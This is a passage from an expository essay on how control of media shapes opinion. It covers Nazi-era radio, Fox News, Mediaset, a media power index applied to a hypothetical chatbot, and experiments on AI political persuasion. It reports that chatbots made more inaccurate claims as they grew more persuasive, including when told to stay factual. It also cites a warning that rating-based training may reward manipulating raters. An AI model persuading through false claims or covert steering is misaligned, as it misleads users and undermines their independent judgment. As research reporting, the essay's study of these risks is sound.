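A lack of one-sidedness may also explain why American research found such weak media effects. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee and one of the sociologists behind that research, began studying campaigns because of what Hitler seemed to achieve with propaganda. He found that the 1940 presidential campaign in Ohio mostly activated leanings voters already had. American presidential candidates usually have similar resources and can answer each other, whereas nobody could answer the Nazis on the radio in March 1933. Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda had its full effect only once the party had begun to control the state and the mass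 media. They point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters' distrust of the established parties to explain the Nazis' earlier rise.

### Why antisemitic broadcasts sometimes backfired

Voters had no choice in elections held after March 1933, so Adena and colleagues used other signs of support for the regime in the later 1930s. They counted the antisemitic letters that people from each town sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. They also counted the Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them to the authorities. Exposure to Nazi radio increased both the letters and the deportations.

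Radio's effect varied greatly between places. It was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which the researchers measured by whether a town's inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, and by the local vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. The effect was also stronger where land ownership had been very unequal, which they take as a sign of popular discontent. In places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history of hostility, radio instead reduced both the letters and the deportations.

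The researchers attribute this to what listeners already believed. Listeners who half believed that Jews were conspiring against Germany heard the government say it was true, while those who were confident the claim was false learned that the government was lying and had reason to distrust its other broadcasts. They might also have been less willing to cooperate with the regime, or might even have hidden a Jewish neighbour.

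The negative effect also helps to show that the broadcasts changed some people's minds. Propaganda can encourage violence without persuading anyone, by signalling that the authorities will not punish it. That signal alone might have had no effect in a tolerant town, but it would hardly have reduced denunciations of Jews there. At least some listeners must therefore have changed their view of the message or of the government. The evidence is for whole towns, though, so it cannot identify which listeners changed their minds. Whether a town had a pogrom in the fourteenth century is also a very indirect measure of what its people thought in 1935.

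These results show a limit to what the Nazi state could do with a near-monopoly on radio. Its broadcasts made existing hatred of Jews more active but met resistance where there was little of it. This limit did not protect Jews in towns where the hatred was already strong.

### Judging a controller by its successors

The Weimar government had a good reason to use the radio as it did, because it was defending a democracy against parties that wanted to end it. Its use of radio seems to have reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 by about four percentage points. But giving one government control of a medium usually means giving it to the next government as well. Anyone arguing for such control therefore has to weigh the harm a plausible successor could do with it as well as the good the present government intends.

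In Germany the danger was easy to foresee. Papen's government centralised the radio in the same half-year that the Nazis became the country's most popular party. Papen himself was a worrying successor to the democrats who had brought politics onto the air in 1929. According to Evans, he wanted to use Hitler's mass support to set up his own authoritarian regime.

The harms can also last longer than the benefits. A democratic government that misuses the radio can lose the next election, and under Weimar the opposition newspapers could tell readers what the stations left out. A dictatorship can use the same stations to help prevent another change of government. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had banned all other parties and closed the independent newspapers. They prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations and for spreading rumours about the regime. They also had a cheap radio mass-produced,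 and the share of households with a radio rose from 33 percent in 1934 to 65 percent in 1938. Germans could not vote the Nazis out, and the regime kept the stations until it lost the war. Even a fairly small chance of such a successor can therefore outweigh the benefits of years of responsible use.

Some of the effects on belief were reversible. Trade unions and both workers' parties reappeared almost at once in 1945, which Evans takes as evidence that the Nazis had never won over most of the working class. But Selb and Munzert cite growing evidence that propaganda under the dictatorship had lasting effects on attitudes.

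The Nazis would probably have seized the radio however it was organised. They closed newspapers that the state had never owned, and nine independent broadcasters were unlikely to hold out against stormtroopers for long. But silencing the newspapers took months, whereas Hitler was on the radio within days of becoming chancellor. Independent stations might have kept him off the air for some of the five weeks before the March election.

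A harder objection is that police forces and armies also pass to the next government, and nobody proposes to do without them. If the estimate for 1930 is right, the Nazis would also have grown faster had the radio stayed apolitical. The possibility of a bad successor therefore does not rule out state control, but it is a reason to prefer arrangements that a new government would have to break openly and over time before it could use them. Weimar's radio had almost no such protection, because the government had dropped its own ban on political content as soon as the ban became inconvenient, and by 1933 a minister could decide what every station broadcast.

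The same reasoning applies to private media. Whoever buys a newspaper or chatbot company also gets its readers or users, so having a responsible owner today is only part of the case for trusting the company.

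## Private media owners and elections: News Corp and Mediaset

Silvio Berlusconi built Italy's main private television network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s, and Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in the United States in October 1996. Both networks had competitors, unlike the German radio stations of March 1933, but still seem to have influenced how people voted. When Berlusconi became prime minister, he also gained control over the state's channels.

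### Fox News and the Republican vote

Republicans are more likely than other people to watch Fox News, so comparing viewers with non-viewers reveals little about the channel's influence. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared towns instead. Local cable companies had room for a limited number of channels, and neighbouring towns got Fox News in different years, depending partly on when their cable company made a deal with it. Using election results from 9,256 towns in 28 states, the study compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox News by 2000 with the change in towns that did not.

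The Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. Voting trends in the two groups of towns had not differed before the channel existed. Because only about 35 percent of households could get Fox News in 2000, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it shifted about 200,000 votes nationally. They think this probably decided that year's close presidential election. Republican Senate candidates also gained about 0.7 points, although Fox News gave most of their races little coverage. This suggests that the channel changed viewers' general politics and not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

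Estimates of the channel's persuasiveness depend on who counts as a viewer. Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if everyone who remembered watching in the past week counts, and 11 to 28 percent if only people who recorded at least half an hour in a viewing diary count.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40 percent of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox News did have it. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but with better data the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

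Once almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it, so Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and a channel's position depended largely on when the local cable company had added it. To check that companies had not given Fox News better positions where people already liked it, Martin and Yurukoglu looked at satellite subscribers, who all saw the same national line-up. The local cable position did not predict how much these subscribers watched Fox News. Among cable viewers, a channel number lower by a typical amount (one standard deviation) added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week. This extra viewing raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whom the position induced to watch.

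The researchers used these results to build a model of viewing and voting. It implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been lower by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved further to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than the two researchers had expected, and that removing the liberal channel MSNBC could also flip a close election.

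The figures for 2004 and 2008 are much less certain than the one for 2000, because they extrapolate from a few extra minutes of viewing to the removal of a whole channel. *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) applied the channel-number method to every presidential election from 2000 to 2020. A typical difference in channel position had little effect in 2000 and 2004. It added a statistically uncertain 0.37 points to the Republican vote in 2008, about 0.5 in 2012 and about 0.6 in both 2016 and 2020. These estimates cannot be compared directly with the 6.34 points, because they measure the effect of a better channel position rather than of the whole channel. But the weak result for 2004 does not fit well with a total effect of 3.59 points that year. The published version, *From viewers to voters* (2024), also reports Republican gains in elections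 for Congress and for governor. There is good evidence that Fox News helped Republicans, but the size of its total effect remains uncertain.

An effect on votes also does not show that the channel misled anyone. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that their result would be the same whether Fox News was a right-wing channel among neutral ones or a centrist channel among liberal ones. Mill would have welcomed a new channel that contradicted the others, and some of the voters Fox News influenced may have heard a good argument for the first time.

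### Mediaset and Italy's state television

Mediaset's non-political programmes won votes for its owner, Silvio Berlusconi. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares Italian towns that could receive Mediaset before 1985, when it showed only light entertainment, with towns that got it later. The timing depended on the order in which the network expanded and the shape of the land. When Berlusconi first stood for election, in 1994, his party won more support in the early towns. An earlier draft, *Voting Alone?* (2013), put the difference at 1 to 2 percentage points. The difference lasted for five elections, over almost two decades.

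The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had watched the entertainment channels as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and Durante and colleagues conclude that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. He probably did not plan this effect, since he entered politics about a decade after these programmes went out. Fox News's slant was visible to any viewer, but Mediaset's influence was very hard to detect because a check of its output for political bias in 1984 would have found none.

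Italy's governing coalition largely controlled the public broadcaster, so Berlusconi gained the state's channels when he became prime minister. For ten years between 1994 and 2011, he controlled six of the seven national channels, three as their owner and three through his office. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) found that public television's news moved to the right after the 2001 election, when power passed from the centre-left to Berlusconi's centre-right coalition.

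Ministers and private owners usually control different channels, so each side's channels can report what the other side hides. In Italy, both public and private channels depended on Silvio Berlusconi when he was prime minister. Besley and Prat's model of bribery assumes that a government has to pay each outlet for its silence, but Berlusconi owned half the channels and oversaw the rest, so he had hardly any outlets left to pay.

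After losing office, Berlusconi kept Mediaset's three private channels, which voters had no power to take from him, and executives he had appointed still gave him influence over the public channels. The Czech Republic also elected a media owner when Andrej Babiš, the most powerful one in the country, became prime minister in 2017 (Kurczy, 2018, *Who Controls the Votes?*).

### How power grows with attention

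These studies measure the effects of two owners' channels and don't show how much an owner with a bigger audience could do. In *Media Power* (2015), Andrea Prat, one of the economists behind the bribery model, works out the most an owner could achieve. He defines an owner's power as the largest election lead that biased news could wipe out.

Ordinary audience figures are not enough to calculate this, because they don't show how many sources each voter follows. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, imagine a country of 15 million voters where 5 million read a newspaper, 5 million watch a news channel and 5 million follow a news website. Each voter might follow one source, or the same 5 million might follow all three and the other 10 million none. Prat therefore starts with individual voters. If someone follows four sources, each gets a quarter of that person's attention.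 A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, and an owner's attention share is the sum for all the sources it owns.

Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all the news were unbiased, but an owner with attention share *a* wants candidate A to win. In the simplest version of the model, each voter remembers one news item, picked at random from the sources they follow, and votes according to that item. A fraction *a* of voters remember an item from the owner's outlets, which always favours A. The rest vote as they would have done anyway, so B's share of the vote falls from *s* to (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can just force a tie when

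(1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2, which means *s* = 1/(2(1 − *a*)).

Without the bias, B would have led by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Putting in the value of *s* gives a lead of *a*/(1 − *a*), which is the power index.

| Owner's attention share | B's vote with unbiased news | Power index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |

In each row, the owner can reduce B's vote to 50 percent. An index of 0.11 means the owner can wipe out a lead of 11 percentage points. From the first row to the last, the attention share increases fivefold but power increases ninefold, because B has to win half of all the votes from people the owner has not influenced, and there are fewer of them as the owner's attention share grows. At an attention share of 50 percent, B would need all of their votes to tie.

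The index is an upper bound because Prat makes assumptions that favour the owner. He assumes that voters believe slanted news as readily as unbiased news and never leave a source because it has become biased. He also assumes that the owner cares only about winning the election, not about profit or journalistic reputation, and that other outlets do not slant their news the opposite way. If voters saw through the bias completely, the owner would have no power unless it controlled every source.

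The assumption that each voter remembers only one item does not always help the owner. If voters follow three outlets, one of them slanted, and remember a great many items, most of those items may favour A even if A is the weaker candidate, and then all of these voters choose A. When Prat sets the number of remembered items to whatever helps the owner most in each group of voters, the index for American companies roughly doubles, though their ranking hardly changes.

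### News Corp's 22 points and 9 percent

Prat calculated the index from a 2012 survey that asked about 3,000 Americans which news sources they used. News Corp, Murdoch's company, came first because of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the simplest version, its attention share of about 18 percent meant it could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points, enough to reverse almost any American presidential election. Comcast, the owner of NBC and MSNBC, could have overturned a lead of 15 points. American television, radio and newspapers all looked unconcentrated by the usual measures of competition, but most voters used very few of the available sources.

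To get a more realistic figure, Prat assumed that only some voters are naive and that the rest are immune to slanted news. If *ν* is the naive share, the index becomes *νa*/(1 − *νa*). By DellaVigna and Kaplan's highest estimate, Fox News shifted the vote by 0.7 points, which changes the gap between the two parties by 1.4 points. Given Fox News's attention share of 16.3 percent, that implies that about 8.5 percent of voters are naive. News Corp would then have a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election, which is the chance that the election would otherwise be close enough for News Corp to change the result. Prat based this on the previous 50 years of presidential elections, in which the gap between the parties had a standard deviation of about 12 points.

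The 9 percent depends heavily on the estimated size of the Fox News effect. The corrected figure of 0.36 points would reduce it to about 5 percent, while the 6.34 points estimated for 2008 would raise it to about 70 percent. In a footnote, Prat calculates from an early version of Martin and Yurukoglu's results that more than 80 percent of voters would be naive. By contrast, research that Prat cites found that party vote shares did not measurably change when partisan newspapers opened or closed in the United States between 1869 and 2004. The naive share may therefore vary greatly between media, and a figure for television cannot simply be applied to chatbots.

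Kennedy and Prat extended the index to 36 countries with a 2017 online survey of more than 72,000 people. The leading organisation in each country had an attention share of about 12 percent on average. In Britain, the most concentrated of these countries, the BBC had 34 percent, which gives an index of about 0.5. News Corp's index in the United States was 0.116, according to Kurczy. This is about half its 2012 value, but the company may not have lost that much influence, because people in the online survey reported following more news, which lowers each source's share. The BBC scored far higher than News Corp because the index measures only what an owner could do if unconstrained, and takes no account of a charter or an independent regulator.

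In the survey, a man with a high income and a graduate degree followed about twice as many sources as a woman with a low income and no college degree. People who follow fewer sources give more attention to each, so an owner has the most power over people who are already poorly informed.

### An invented chatbot

The formula can show what happens when a chatbot replaces other news sources. Suppose 40 percent of voters get their news from a hypothetical chatbot. The table shows the largest lead its owner could wipe out, first if all voters are naive and then if 8.5 percent are, which is the figure Prat derived for Fox News.

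| Other sources that each user keeps | Chatbot's attention share | Lead it could wipe out, all voters naive | Lead it could wipe out, 8.5% naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 8% | 9 points | 0.7 points |
| One | 20% | 25 points | 1.7 points |
| None | 40% | 67 points | 3.5 points |

The chatbot has the same number of users in every row. As users drop their other sources, the owner's power rises nearly eightfold if everyone is naive, and about fivefold if few people are. A regulator who counted only users would miss this increase. An owner who also controlled a social network, as Elon Musk does with X and the chatbot Grok, would add that network's attention share to the chatbot's.

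A chatbot counts as a single source, even if it draws on dozens of newspapers, if its owner can decide which articles it uses and how it summarises them. The user then depends on that one owner for all of them. Prat counts news aggregators such as Google News as sources for much the same reason. No real chatbot is close to the bottom row, since very few people yet rely on AI as their main source of news.

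### Whether viewers and rivals restrain an owner

Defenders of private ownership can reply that Prat's assumptions leave out two checks on owners. Viewers who notice a slant can change channels, and rivals have a strong incentive to expose it, while a government with a monopoly faces neither risk.

Durante and Knight found that some left-wing Italian viewers switched from the main public channel after the 2001 election to another public channel, which the left had controlled before the election and still controlled. Right-wing viewers watched more public television than before because it had moved closer to their views, though it remained to the left of Berlusconi's own channels. This switching offset only part of public television's move to the right, and it depended on the government leaving one public channel under the left's control.

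Fox News had a commercial reason to be less partisan. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that in 2008 a more centrist Fox News would have added about 35 minutes a week to its average viewing time of roughly an hour. Its actual slant was slightly further right than the one they estimate would have won the Republicans the most votes. This does not prove that Murdoch gave up money for influence. Advertisers may pay more for a smaller but richer audience, and cable companies, whose fees provided most of the channel's revenue, may pay more for a channel unlike the others.

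Viewers limit a channel's power by avoiding it when they disagree with it. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated ten years of viewing with and without people's preference for news that matches their views. Without that preference, many more left-leaning people watched Fox News and the whole electorate moved to the right. With it, they mostly stayed away, but people who watched a slanted channel moved towards its views and then watched it more. Political polarisation rose by about 2.5 percent, which is small but similar to the rise that surveys of the American public show over a decade. Being able to switch channels therefore protects viewers who leave much better than those who stay.

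People who switch from one medium to another may stay with the same owner. *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms* (Kim and Carlson, 2026) measured the channel's audience on television, its website and four social media platforms in April 2022. Direct engagement was limited and highly concentrated on each platform, but about half of the people who consumed Fox News did so on more than one.

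The evidence on rivals is also mixed. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels, as defenders of private ownership would expect. But Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that MSNBC's move to the left after 2006 took only 0.09 points from the Republicans in 2008, because its audience was small and its views were not very far from CNN's. Exposing a slant may not help much either. Fox News's conservative leaning should have been clear to viewers by 2000, and if they had only needed time to allow for it, the effect should have faded after that. DellaVigna and Kaplan report that it was no smaller in 2004.

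Competition still matters, because a single owner of all the channels could shift votes much more than the owner of any one channel. Martin and Yurukoglu calculated how far each channel could have moved the 2008 vote by choosing the most effective slant for either party. CNN could have moved it by 19 points and Fox News by 16, but one owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC could have moved it by 29. For this reason, Prat suggests using the power index to assess media mergers.

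Rival outlets could not have countered Mediaset's early programmes with corrections, because the programmes contained no political claims, and viewers who enjoyed them had no reason to change channels.

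## How far chatbots change political opinions

Unlike Murdoch's and Berlusconi's television channels, a chatbot can answer every objection a person raises within seconds. Two large studies published in December 2025 both found that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot usually changed people's political opinions more than political advertising does. A third study, in 2026, found that most of the change in its participants' opinions had worn off after several months.

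### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign in real elections. For the American experiment, they recruited 2,306 people about two months before the 2024 presidential vote and randomly assigned each person a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots were told to be respectful and keep to the facts, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported.

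A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The first shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, which would have made them harder to persuade. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

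Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on such a scale still opposes the candidate, so a 10-point shift does not mean that 10 percent of voters changed sides. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported changing how they intended to vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political researcher Lisa Argyle pointed out that participants felt warmer towards the opposing candidate without thinking less of their own. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

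Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stay factual. A campaign that used such a chatbot would spread more or fewer errors depending on what the model had learned.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The other 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested which choices by a model's maker or user make it more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive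 conversation.

The strongest commercial models moved opinion by 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o, which readers could not reply to, moved it by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than that. The results for the larger GPT-4.5 were similar, so roughly a third of a chatbot's effect came from the conversation itself. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

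The table shows how much each lever added to a model's effect, and who is in a position to use it.

| Lever | Points added | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | The few companies and governments that can pay for it |
| The developer's own post-training | 3.5 between two versions of GPT-4o | The model's developer |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | Anyone with some technical skill and data from past conversations |
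| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | The developer, a business building on the model, or a user |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | Whoever holds data on users |

OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and they were thought to be the same size. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may reward it for manipulating the raters.

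For a 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. They report that this raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9. That made the model, which is free and can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations added almost nothing.

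Tailoring messages to the individual helped surprisingly little, given how much people have worried about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other studies, some of which found gains of about 3 points and others little or no gain. Of the eight instructions tested, telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

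These results mean that more groups can use AI to persuade people than the cost of training a leading model would suggest. A small campaign can write the best instruction in a minute and can train a free model to choose its replies. But it lacks people to talk to, whereas the owner of a popular chatbot already has them. The owner's advantage therefore comes more from reach than from a more persuasive model.

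### Accuracy and persuasiveness

Raters judged 81 percent of the chatbots' claims to be accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive version.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. Someone who controls a chatbot and wants only to persuade could therefore spread many false claims without meaning to lie.

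A chatbot designed to use all the levers together would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot in the study.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

A government or company that wants to persuade people one by one can already hire canvassers, so AI adds to its power only if it persuades better or costs less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the control condition, participants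 chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 points |
| Champion debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| Champion debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters were paid to prepare, had picked the issues, and could win up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A controller with enough money could hire people who argue as well as the limited AI, but not millions of them.

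The AI also led people to give more money to charity. Participants in the fourth experiment could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the other person felt lied to (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Mill expected error to lose when people hear it challenged, but in these conversations only the listener could challenge it. Whether the claims are true therefore depends mainly on whoever builds and instructs the chatbot.

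In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months the fundraising conversations no longer had a detectable effect on giving.

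The best estimate for British policy issues is a shift of about 9 to 13 points immediately after one conversation with a leading model, three or four points after a month, and about two after ten months. The 2025 study used 707 issues, while the 2026 study used ten that debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well, so the larger shift in 2026 does not show that newer models are more persuasive. Based on the American results, opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change.

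### Why real effects may be smaller

Both Hackenburg studies paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had already agreed to join a study. The policy conversations in the 2026 study had a median length of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to discuss immigration policy with a campaign's chatbot for that long.

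By a rough calculation, if 5 percent of voters had one conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 study, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points after ten months. The initial shift could decide a very close vote if the conversations took place in the last few days, but it is far too small to amount to control of public thought.

The owner of a popular chatbot would have less trouble reaching voters than a campaign would, because people already use the chatbot every day for other reasons. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, told Science News that a chatbot might bring up politics unasked, for instance by telling someone who wants a dinner recipe that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of many short conversations add up or whether people learn to ignore them. The experiments so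 far are therefore much more informative about campaigns that have to seek out voters than about the companies with the greatest reach.

People may also become easier to persuade as they rely on chatbots more. Yang and colleagues describe the risk of cognitive offloading, in which people hand so much of their thinking to AI that their own abilities decline. They expect cognitive offloading and persuasion to make each other more dangerous. In a 2026 result that fits this concern, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This doesn't show that using chatbots makes people less knowledgeable, and a chatbot that explains an issue well could make them more so.

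#### Simulated AI accounts

A campaign could avoid having to win people's attention by sending AI accounts into discussions they already follow. This has been measured only in simulations, in which other LLMs played the people. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 200 LLMs imitated Reddit users with known opinions, and 80 more argued against the majority for 50 rounds. The share of simulated users who opposed capitalism rose from 2 to 35 percent. On abortion, the share holding the minority view rose from 7.5 to 20 percent, and on feminism it barely changed.

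In a simulated debate about abortion, 40 AI accounts had a visible effect on opinion, but five or 20 did not. When 80 accounts left after ten rounds, opinion soon returned most of the way to where it would have been without them, but when they left after 30 rounds, the change lasted. A single AI account among 50 simulated users also had a large effect when every user saw its posts, which suggests that the company that ranks posts could matter more than the number of accounts.

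These percentages are not estimates for real people, because an LLM playing a Reddit user reads every post it receives and has no friends or job outside the discussion. He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the consensus, and call the consensus on capitalism weak. But in the runs without AI accounts, capitalism ended with a larger majority than abortion or feminism did. The simulations are useful mainly for suggesting what to measure on a real platform, such as whether AI accounts have no effect below some minimum number.

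#### Rivals and corrections

In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. Real campaigns answer each other, as they did in the 1940 presidential race in Ohio, where Lazarsfeld found so little persuasion. If both parties have equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, but only if the same voters hear both sides. Someone who uses one chatbot may hear only what its owner allows. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access could even increase the power of the companies that build the models, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. If the companies did not let the leading models defend a party's position, that party would have to use a weaker model.

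Warnings seem to help less than rivals do. The American, Canadian and Polish participants knew that they were talking to an AI that wanted to persuade them, but it still changed their opinions. The 2026 study cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. There is some evidence that people who know more about how AI models work are harder to persuade.

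Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Rand and others have found that conversations with a chatbot reduce belief in conspiracy theories. According to Waldron, this also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments themselves seem to have been persuasive. A public health agency could use chatbots in the same way to correct a rumour about a vaccine. But research cited in the 2026 study shows that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot makes public opinion more or less accurate therefore depends on its instructions and on what people would have read or heard without it.

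### Why a controller might want a divided public

If persuasion becomes cheap, people in power may use persuasion more often and for different ends. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this with an "elite" that can govern only with majority support. The result is the same whether the elite is selfish or wants what is best for the country. Each period of the model, which can be thought of as a year, has three steps.

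1. The elite learns which of two policies it wants. Next year it may want the other one.
2. It can pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.
3. The majority's policy takes effect. If the public is evenly split, the elite chooses.

Suppose that moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*², that getting the right policy is worth 200, and that the elite is equally likely to want either of two policies next year. Support for the policy it wants now is 60 percent. If it leaves opinion alone and then wants the other policy, it must spend 100 to move support by 10 points and reach an even split. Its expected cost is therefore 50. If it spends 9 now to reduce support to 57 percent, the expected cost next year falls to 24.5, for a total of 33.5. The elite therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently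 wants.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite of this kind never moves opinion away from an even split, and calls this a "polarization pull". In this model, a ruler who may have to change course prefers a divided public, because a little persuasion can move it either way. Propaganda is more often thought to aim at making everyone agree.

Cheaper persuasion gives an elite more reason to move opinion towards an even split. In the example, an elite that starts with 75 percent support for its policy leaves opinion alone, because reversing the majority would cost 625 and getting the policy it wants is worth only 200. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a quarter, reversing the majority would cost about 156, and the elite would begin pushing support down towards 67 percent.

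An elite with a rival has less reason to keep the public evenly split, because the next government could exploit that split just as easily. If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, each may try to leave behind a majority too large for the other to overturn. At the original cost of persuasion, a rival willing to pay 200 can move support by 14 points, so a majority of just over 64 percent would be safe. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". At a quarter of the cost, the rival could move support by 28 points, and a safe majority would have to exceed 78 percent. If persuasion became cheap enough, no majority would be safe, and in Kunievsky's calculations for a long rivalry, both elites then go back to dividing the public.

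Kunievsky's model lets only the elite in power move opinion, so it leaves out any response from the opposition in the same year. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean an even split in support for a policy, which can exist without hostility between the two sides. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite moved it until someone pays to move it again. The follow-up in September 2026 suggests otherwise, since about 85 percent of the AI's effect had disappeared within ten months. An elite that prepared public opinion a year in advance would lose most of the effect, so it would have less reason to do so. It would have to keep talking to people, which is much easier for whoever already runs the chatbot they use.

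## China's control of the internet, chatbots and training text

The Chinese government decides which foreign websites people in China can open, and it sets rules for what chatbots may tell them. It also influences chatbots that American companies run, because they learned partly from text the Chinese state wrote. Blocking websites is the oldest of these methods and has the best evidence of an effect on people's beliefs.

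### Free access to blocked news

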